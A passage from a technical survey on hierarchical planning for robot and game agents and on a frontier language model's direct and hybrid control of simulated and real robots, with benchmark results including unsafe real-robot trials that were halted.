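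With only ten trials, the gains from search on each task could be due to chance. A separate test on recorded situations gives better evidence that search helps. For books in starting orders that were absent from the training data, the planner chose the right next swap 50.0% of the time with one proposal and 74.0% with search. Predicting one step ahead and picking the highest-rated proposal reached only 57.5%. Accuracy levelled off as the developers allowed more computation. Search also can't fix a poor grip, and most of the failures in making tea came when the robot attached the lid or inserted the straw.

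### Giving credit to plans and actions

The robot systems above learned mainly by imitation. A language model that learns to plan and act through reinforcement learning must also learn from sparse rewards whether its plans or its actions caused a failure. An agent may fail to put a clean cup in a cabinet because it chose the wrong subgoal, abandoned the right one too early, or carried it out badly.

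*Divide and Conquer* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents GLIDER, a system whose planning and acting levels share one language model but have separate rewards. The prompt determines whether the model plans or acts. The planning level receives all the reward that the environment gives while a subgoal is in force. The acting level receives 1 when it completes the subgoal and 0 otherwise. If the task is to boil water and the subgoal is to reach the kitchen, the acting level receives its reward on arrival, even if the water never boils. Separating the rewards follows Dayan and Hinton's principle of reward hiding.

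GLIDER learns offline, from recorded attempts. It first imitates them, then trains again with more weight on the better decisions. The weight is exp(A/λ), where the advantage A measures how much better a decision was than expected and λ controls how strongly the advantage affects the weight. With λ = 1, a decision with an advantage of 0.5 counts about 2.7 times as much as one with an advantage of −0.5. Training changes only small parts added to the language model and leaves its original parameters frozen. GLIDER outperformed single-level methods on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, two text-based environments for household tasks and science experiments. It can also keep learning from new attempts, which matters because the recordings may not show how well the planner's subgoals suit the newly trained acting level.

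*HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model to make both planning and control decisions in a single reply. At each turn, the model writes "SWITCH" or "KEEP", then the current subgoal, then an action. The switch decision serves as a completion test, and the model learns when to switch.

HiPER uses two value estimates. V_high(s) is the expected future reward if the agent chooses a new subgoal in state s, and V_low(s, g) is the expected future reward if it continues with subgoal g. In their simplest form, the learning signals are:

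action = r + γ V_next − V_low(s, g)

subgoal = R + γᵏ V_high(s_end) − V_high(s_start)

switch = (q − β) × [V_high(s) − V_low(s, g_old)]

Here r is the reward for one step, and R is the discounted reward over the k steps spent on a subgoal. V_next is the value of the following state, which comes from V_low while the subgoal continues and from V_high when it ends. q is 1 if the agent switched subgoals and 0 if it kept its subgoal, and β is the agent's probability of switching. The full method also accounts for later steps.

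Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent has to clean a cup and put it in a cabinet, with a reward of 1 for success and no discounting. When it chooses the subgoal "find a cup", V_high is 0.50. Three actions later it is holding a cup and V_high is 0.70, so the subgoal gets a credit of 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20, although the task isn't finished. If one of those actions was opening an empty drawer, which lowered V_low from 0.55 to 0.50, that action gets a credit of −0.05.

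The agent should now change its subgoal, because looking for another cup would waste time. Say V_low for "find a cup" has dropped to 0.40 and β is 0.6. If the agent switches, the signal is 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.12, which makes switching more likely next time. If it keeps the subgoal, the signal is −0.6 × 0.30 = −0.18, which makes keeping it less likely.

With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, HiPER succeeded in 97.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 83.3% of tasks in WebShop, a simulated shopping site. GiGPO, the best earlier method in the comparison, achieved 90.8% and 75.2%, and PPO achieved 82.8% and 68.7%. Peng and colleagues also gave the other methods HiPER's three-part reply format, to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the credit assignment. The next table shows success rates on ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaged over three training runs.

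| Training method | Ordinary format | Three-part format |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68.2% | 81.3% |
| GRPO | 71.1% | 69.8% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 91.1% |
| HiPER | not applicable | 95.3% |

HiPER builds on PPO, so the first row is the most informative. The format alone added 13 points, and the new way of assigning credit added another 14. HiPER's lead over GiGPO with the same format is only about 4 points and could be due to chance.

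Both environments accept actions as text and handle the physical details, so neither HiPER nor GLIDER had to learn the timing of key presses or the path of an arm. HiPER also departs from reward hiding by crediting actions for improving the agent's chance of completing the whole task, whether or not they carry out the subgoal. If the model writes "find a cup" but does something more useful, training reinforces the useful action. The written subgoals were sensible in the examples Peng and colleagues give, but the reward doesn't require the actions to match them.

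### Game policies that use native controls

Some game policies plan and act through the keyboard and mouse without ready-made skills. In *GameWAM*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that predicts upcoming images of the game and the keyboard and mouse actions that lead to them. Controls can work differently in menus than in the game itself, so the model also predicts at every step which of the two it is in. It succeeded about as often as the comparison agents while using fewer actions.

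GameWAM turns random numbers into actions. Guo and colleagues found that slow patterns in those numbers systematically affected which way the camera turned, even when everything else was the same. A policy's random input can therefore determine a choice that was left open. A written subgoal such as "look for the door on the left" might reduce this effect, but only if the policy had learned to follow it.

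The agents in *Game2Player* (2026) output an action and a sentence explaining it. An action can be a timed sequence of key presses, much like AutoPILOT's macros. The paper also introduces PlayerBench, which has 287 tasks in 50 games, including platformers, shooters and puzzles. The explanation is easier to inspect than a bare key press, but it isn't a subgoal that a person could edit to change what the agent does.

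### Reasons to keep the models separate

Separate models are easier to replace. Hu, Shridhar and colleagues tried five Gemini planners and three Qwen planners without retraining the VLAs for each one. Researchers have since used GPT-6 Astra to correct π0.5's movements. Swapping planners works only if the VLA can follow the new planner's wording, as results with the fine-tuned controllers showed.

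The two models can also differ in size and speed. τ0-VLA's planner is more than four times as large as the model behind its controller, and it can pause to search when a decision is difficult. A single network can plan less often than it moves, as π0.5 does, but its planning and control still share most of their weights. Making the network larger to improve its plans would probably make each movement slower to compute.

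Training a vision-language model on robot actions can damage its ability to reason, which is another reason not to train the planner on them. Joint training can be set up to limit the damage. π0.5 kept training on web images and text, and in the first stage of training τ0-VLA's controller, action errors didn't change the language model's weights.

Readable subgoals are a weaker argument for separation, because the single-model systems π0.5 and HiPER also write their subgoals in words. How the movement depends on those words matters more. In Hi Robot and π0.5, the part that moves the robot doesn't receive the original request, so the planner can change what the robot tries to do only by changing the subtask. A person can correct the robot in the same way.

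### Reasons to train them together

A joint system can avoid losing information between the planner and the controller, but using one network doesn't guarantee this. π0.5 still reduces the task to a short phrase before generating actions. If someone asks for the dishes to be put away quietly and the subtask is only "pick up the plate", the word "quietly" has no effect. Avoiding the loss requires a richer connection, such as LCB's vectors, or giving the controller the full request, though the controller may then ignore the subtask.

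Joint training can also teach the planner what its controller can do. π0.5's success against a human expert suggests it learned to choose subtasks it could carry out well. But Hi Robot's planner learned from the same kinds of labelled skills as its VLA, and the summary of ten earlier attempts gave a frozen planner some of this knowledge through a few sentences in its prompt. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Hi Robot's two models learn about each other's abilities only through their training examples, so a planner that learned from the VLA's successes and failures might do better.

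The best evidence for a shared network is that π0.5 controlled the robot better after being trained to name subtasks, even when it didn't name them during the task. None of these studies tests whether sharing weights is worth the loss of flexibility. That would require training one network and a pair of networks on the same data, with the same total size and the same written subtasks. If a developer already has a VLA that responds well to varied wording, adding a planner is the easier first step, and it nearly doubled the success rate in the LIBERO tests.

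## Can a frozen language model control a robot directly?

In all the robot systems of the previous section, a trained network produced the movements. In direct control, as Zhang and colleagues define it, no learned policy comes between the language model and the robot, and the model's weights stay fixed, with no training on the robot or its tasks. Ordinary software may still calculate joint angles and plan paths. In hybrid control, the language model works with a learned policy that supplies some of the movement.

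Until recently, language models could barely control robots directly. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which GPT-4 generated arm movements, but it relied on separate models to find and outline the objects. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that frontier models completed at most 5.5% of LIBERO tasks when they controlled the robot directly. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, does much better, though its results are very uneven.

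### One turn at the controls

Zhang and colleagues tested Astra on all 42 tasks in RoboDojo, with a simulated two-armed robot. Each turn works as follows:

1. The model receives three colour images, one from the robot's head and one from each wrist. It also gets 14 numbers for the position, angle and opening of the two grippers, the current joint angles, and the number of simulation steps left. It gets no depth measurements or object coordinates.
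2. The model requests new values for any of the 14 numbers and adds a short note explaining the move. It might change only the height of the right hand, in which case everything else stays where it is.
3. Software checks the request and looks for a path. If the target is out of reach, the robot stays still and the model gets an error message.
4. Otherwise the robot makes the move. The next observation includes how far the hand ended up from the target, for example 20 millimetres.

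The model has up to 100 turns and no ready-made "pick" or "place" command. It can give up, but only the simulator can mark the attempt as successful. The prompt keeps the text of earlier turns but only the images from the last two.

### Ahead on average, with large gaps

Astra had a 22.48% success rate over 2,100 trials, higher than all 40 trained policies on RoboDojo's public leaderboard. The table breaks this down by type of task and compares Astra with DM0.5, the best of those policies, and with GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model that used the same interface.

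| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.00% | 2.08% | 2.75% |
| Generalization to varied scenes | 30.50% | 10.95% | 0.00% |
| Memory | 38.67% | 47.44% | 1.67% |
| Long tasks | 8.25% | 19.50% | 0.00% |
| Precision | 4.00% | 16.75% | 0.00% |
| Average | 22.48% | 19.34% | 0.88% |

Both language models had the same software for calculating joint movements, so that software can't explain Astra's success. A third model, DeepSeek-Flash, reached only 1.92% in a smaller test, so Astra's result doesn't apply to language models in general. Astra also led DM0.5 by only about 3 points, and DM0.5 did better in three of the five categories.

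Individual tasks show much larger differences.

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Best public policy |
|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| Arrange digits into the largest number | 60.0% | 4.7% |
| Solve an equation | 40.0% | 0.0% |
| Build a tower | 2.0% | 78.7% |
| Insert tubes into a rack | 0.0% | 59.3% |
| Play tic-tac-toe | 0.0% | 58.7% |
| Make a kong, a move in mahjong | 0.0% | 90.0% |

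Astra was generally better at tasks that depend on understanding the instruction than at those that need precise movement. But it never completed the mahjong or tic-tac-toe task, though both games have rules to understand. In one mahjong episode, it picked out the tile that matched the opponent's, so working out the right move was evidently not the main obstacle. In a tower-building episode, it knocked over the tower it had already built while reaching for the next block.

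The comparison with the public policies isn't quite fair, because the language models received text that the policies on the leaderboard did not. It described each task and its scoring stages, using information from RoboDojo's wiki, such as the rule that an object must rise at least 10 centimetres to count as picked up. It also gave general advice, such as using an idle wrist camera to inspect the work area. This text may have helped Astra, but it can't be enough by itself, since GPT-5.5 had it too. The interface, on the other hand, may have held Astra back, because a list of target positions is a poor way to describe pouring or sweeping.

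Astra could correct some mistakes during a trial. Zhang and colleagues took eight pick-up scenes that it could normally solve and interfered with its cameras or movements. It still succeeded in all eight with the images upside down, in six with them mirrored, and in three when every move missed its target by about 10 centimetres in a random direction. When the researchers reversed the signs of the coordinates, it succeeded in four. In one of these episodes, after the table's near edge came into view, Astra wrote that it had confused forwards with backwards. However, the reversed limits in the tool's description may have helped it detect the change, and the researchers did not run the same test on a trained policy.

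### Why the real-robot trials ended

Zhang and colleagues stopped RoboDojo's official trials on real robots early because Astra repeatedly made unreasonable or unsafe movements. Some of these movements damaged equipment, but nobody was hurt.

The researchers kept the records of 33 trials on 12 tasks. Only one, stacking bowls, was a complete success, and four others earned partial credit. The sample is too selective to give a success rate, but Astra seemed better at interpreting the tasks than at carrying them out safely. The software had checked whether each target was within reach, but that doesn't guarantee that the arm will avoid everything on the way. The researchers call for independent safety checks and stopping mechanisms because the model's judgment was not enough.

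### Correcting another policy's movements

A team at the robotics company Galbot compared direct and hybrid control in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026). In the team's hybrid system for RoboDojo, π0.5 proposes the next 50 steps, about two seconds of movement. Software shows Astra where the proposal would take the hands. Astra can accept up to the first 15 steps or replace the proposal with its own correction of one to five steps. Astra then gets a new observation, and π0.5 makes another proposal.

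Each row of the table covers 50 trials per method, except that the figure for π0.5 on RoboDojo comes from published results, adjusted to the same mix of tasks.

| Test | π0.5 alone | Direct control | Hybrid control |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo, ten tasks (success) | 15.67% | 26% | 48% |
| RoboLab, ten tasks (success) | 36% | 98% | 92% |
| Robot hands with fingers, ten tasks (score out of 100) | 44.2 | 16.6 | 61.6 |

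On RoboDojo, the robot followed π0.5's proposals for 85.6% of its steps and Astra's corrections for the rest. These shares don't measure how much each contributed, because one correction can decide whether a task succeeds. In a test with two robot hands stacking disks on a peg, π0.5 was about to release a disk that was still above the stack. Astra delayed the release, lowered the disk in short movements until it touched the stack, and then let π0.5 open the hand and withdraw.

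Hybrid control helped most with long tasks and tasks with a lot of contact. It raised success at putting bottles in a bin from one trial in five to all five, and at building a tower from none to three out of five. But it was worse at sorting objects, which it did correctly three times out of five, while direct control succeeded every time. The averages on the ten RoboDojo tasks aren't comparable with Astra's 22.48% on the full set, because many of the ten were difficult for π0.5.

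π0.5's contribution is clearer in the tests with fingered hands, which have 22 joints each. π0.5 had learned from 100 demonstrations of each task. When Astra controlled the fingers directly, it sometimes closed them all at once and pushed the object away. The hybrid system scored 61.6, compared with 44.2 for π0.5 alone, with Astra changing only 12% of the steps, for example by redirecting the hand after a missed grasp. When an object fell into a position that π0.5 couldn't handle, Astra had to invent a new grasp and often failed.

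### Why direct control won on RoboLab

RoboLab mostly involves picking up objects with one arm and putting them somewhere else. Astra could already do this well, and π0.5 could help less. This version of π0.5 was trained on DROID, a large collection of robot recordings, but not on RoboLab's tasks. On RoboDojo, the Galbot team used a version trained on the benchmark's tasks. The team suggests that a trained policy is useful when its learned behavior suits the task, and that otherwise Astra wastes decisions correcting it.

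The RoboLab result is weak evidence for this, because 98% and 92% differ by only three trials. The protocol also allowed Astra repeat attempts, and two of the direct-control attempts had a limit of 500 decisions instead of the usual 180. The other policies' scores came from their first five runs of each task, so their gap with Astra is probably exaggerated too.

A test on RoboCasa365, a set of simulated household tasks, supports the explanation better because it includes both tasks from π0.5's training and new combinations of actions. All three methods started from the same situations. In this test, Astra could also rewrite π0.5's instruction as a subgoal, and did so in 66 of the 75 hybrid episodes.

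| Tasks (25 trials per method) | π0.5 alone | Direct control | Hybrid control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single actions from π0.5's training | 13 | 7 | 13 |
| Combinations from π0.5's training | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| New combinations | 1 | 14 | 9 |

Hybrid control did better than direct control on the familiar tasks and worse on the new ones, as the explanation predicts. Hybrid control had 29 successes in total and direct control had 25, which is too close to show that either design is better overall. The two versions of Astra also managed their prompts differently, which could explain some of the pattern.

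A supervisor can also make a good policy perform worse by intervening when it should leave the policy alone. π0.5 alone set up a mug in a coffee machine in three of five trials and washed lettuce in two of five. With Astra in charge or supervising, the robot never completed either task. In one disk-stacking trial, Astra's corrections moved the disk away from the peg until Astra handed control back to π0.5.

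Supervision also uses many tokens. Over 50 RoboDojo trials, hybrid control used 625 million tokens and direct control used 1.13 billion. Both totals are high mostly because the models reprocess the same history at each turn. π0.5 supplied more than five-sixths of the movement under hybrid control, but token use fell by only 45% because Astra still had to review its proposals. On RoboCasa365, hybrid control needed more model calls than direct control.

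### Five attempts at walking

The Galbot team also had Astra guide a simulated humanoid robot through an obstacle course to a goal about 9 metres away. For each half-second of movement, Astra had to write 1,625 consistent numbers describing the body's height, tilt, speed and joint positions. A trained controller then tried to follow them, so this was a form of hybrid control, but Astra had to construct the whole movement.

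None of Astra's five attempts reached the goal. In the first, the robot got 1.6 metres closer and fell. In the next three, it stayed upright but hardly moved. Before the fifth, the researchers gave Astra a recording of walking from another course. The robot then stayed up for the full 30 seconds but ended 6.5 metres from the goal and had not reached the main obstacles. Astra could use notes from earlier attempts, so the attempts were not independent. PASSAGE, a system trained to generate such movements, reached the goal in 13 seconds.

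The final attempt took 250 calls to Astra, averaging 39.86 seconds each, so half a minute of walking required more than two and three-quarter hours of calls. The simulation paused during every call, but a real robot can't pause while it is off balance.

Astra did much better when other software controlled the legs. In simulated buildings, it chose among 25-centimetre steps, 30-degree turns and stopping, using one forward camera. It followed spoken-style directions to the right place in 46 of 50 trials and found a named type of object in 41 of 50. On HumanoidBench, trained whole-body controllers carried out its commands, such as a walking speed and direction. Astra beat the best published score from three reinforcement-learning methods on 13 of 30 tasks, though its average score reached the benchmark's success threshold on only six. Its commands also relied on calibrated movements and information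 about the simulator's state that a camera wouldn't provide.

### Depth, touch and demonstrations

*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested in October how much more information about the scene would improve Astra's control of a simulated arm. On four difficult tasks, Astra succeeded in 47.5% of 40 trials with ordinary images. Adding each camera's position and optical settings raised this to 60.0%, and adding an exact depth map instead raised it to 67.5%. When Astra had the camera data but had to estimate distances itself, its average errors in three examples were between 2 and 4 centimetres. Errors of this size may not matter when reaching for a bowl, but they are far too large for inserting a plug.

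Touch made a larger difference. On five tasks, such as inserting an HDMI plug, with 100 trials in total for each condition, Astra succeeded 14% of the time with camera images alone and 16% with touch alone. Adding pictures from the touch sensors to the camera images raised success to 30%, and adding the measured forces as text instead raised it to 50%. The same information was evidently easier for Astra to use as numbers than as unfamiliar pictures. In one trial, a rise in the forces showed that the plug was blocked, so Astra backed off, adjusted its position and tried again.

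The evidence on demonstrations is mixed. Zhang and colleagues showed Astra one successful example of a RoboDojo task in a different layout. Its success rate over 340 trials fell from 22.9% to 17.9% when the example consisted of images and hand positions, and to 12.9% when it was a written description. The written descriptions turned 18 failures into successes but 52 successes into failures. The researchers suggest that Astra may have copied positions that didn't suit the new layout.

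Zhou and colleagues found the opposite on five LIBERO-Plus tasks, again with examples from altered scenes.

| What Astra received | Success in 50 trials |
|---|---|
| No demonstration | 64% |
| First and last images | 46% |
| Images from the whole sequence | 64% |
| Written steps | 78% |
| Images and recorded movements | 82% |
| Images, recorded movements and written steps | 86% |

Images alone didn't help. In one task, the images led Astra to the right bowl, inside a cabinet drawer, but it still tried a grasp that the cabinet blocked. A written description led it to a suitable approach. For a mug in a microwave, recorded movements led it to turn the gripper instead of repeatedly reaching down into the door.

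The two studies used different tasks and prompts, so the reason for their disagreement isn't clear. In the RoboDojo tests, Astra already had a written description of the task and its scoring stages, so a written demonstration had less to add. Without a demonstration, Astra also failed every attempt at 15 of the 34 tasks, and adding one rarely helped with those.

Zhou and colleagues also built LIBERO-GeoMotion, a set of 36 scenes in which the goal is easy to understand but the movement is awkward. In one, the robot has to turn a long bar to fit it through a narrow opening. Astra succeeded in 4 scenes without demonstrations and 18 with them. It never managed to store a package in a drawer, even with a demonstration.

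The pattern was similar on a real two-armed robot. Astra placed a block in a bowl in all five trials without help, but never picked up a mango that was too long for the gripper to grasp lengthwise. The instruction "grasp the mango" doesn't specify which way to turn the gripper. After one demonstration showed this, Astra succeeded in three of five trials. Across five tasks, success rose from 10 of 25 trials to 20 with a demonstration. Safety remained a problem, as Astra knocked over a shelf while rearranging the objects on it.

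### How much control do language models still leave open?

Astra's results are consistent with only the weaker version of the argument from pretraining, which is that a model that can identify what should happen next may still not control a robot precisely, safely or quickly enough.

Continuous contact is the clearest remaining weakness. The Galbot team had Astra control a robot hand that was already holding an object and keep turning the object at a set speed, then compared it with policies trained by reinforcement learning for each task. Neither controller dropped a block in any of five trials, but the trained policy kept the block within about 6 degrees of the moving target 63.5% of the time, compared with 4.4% for Astra. Astra kept its grip but did not reposition its fingers quickly enough. The trained policy made a decision at every step, up to five times as often as Astra, and received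 more suitable observations.

Astra is slow even on tasks it can do. Zhou and colleagues measured an average of 7.8 minutes per LIBERO-Plus trial and 28.4 minutes per RoboDojo trial. StarVLA, a family of trained policies, was about nine times as fast on LIBERO-Plus and more than ten times as fast on RoboDojo, although the settings weren't identical.

Astra can avoid some of this delay by writing a controller, as language models did in the browser games. Zhang and colleagues had it write a program that plays a simulated piano with two robot hands by sending 45 joint commands every 0.05 seconds. After 33 attempts, its two-handed "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" scored 0.902 out of 1 for correct notes, compared with 0.886 for a reinforcement-learning policy. A passage from a Chopin nocturne reached only 0.599 after 150 attempts. The "Twinkle" program's score fell to 0.683 when the researchers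 moved the tune up two semitones, so much of its skill was specific to the original keys.

Practice can help without changing the model's weights. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* describes EmbodiedEvo, in which a coding agent practises on one scene of each RoboDojo task and saves programs and written lessons. These raised success on new scenes from 8.50% to 30.17%, but Astra still has to reason through every trial, at an average cost of $5.73 each.
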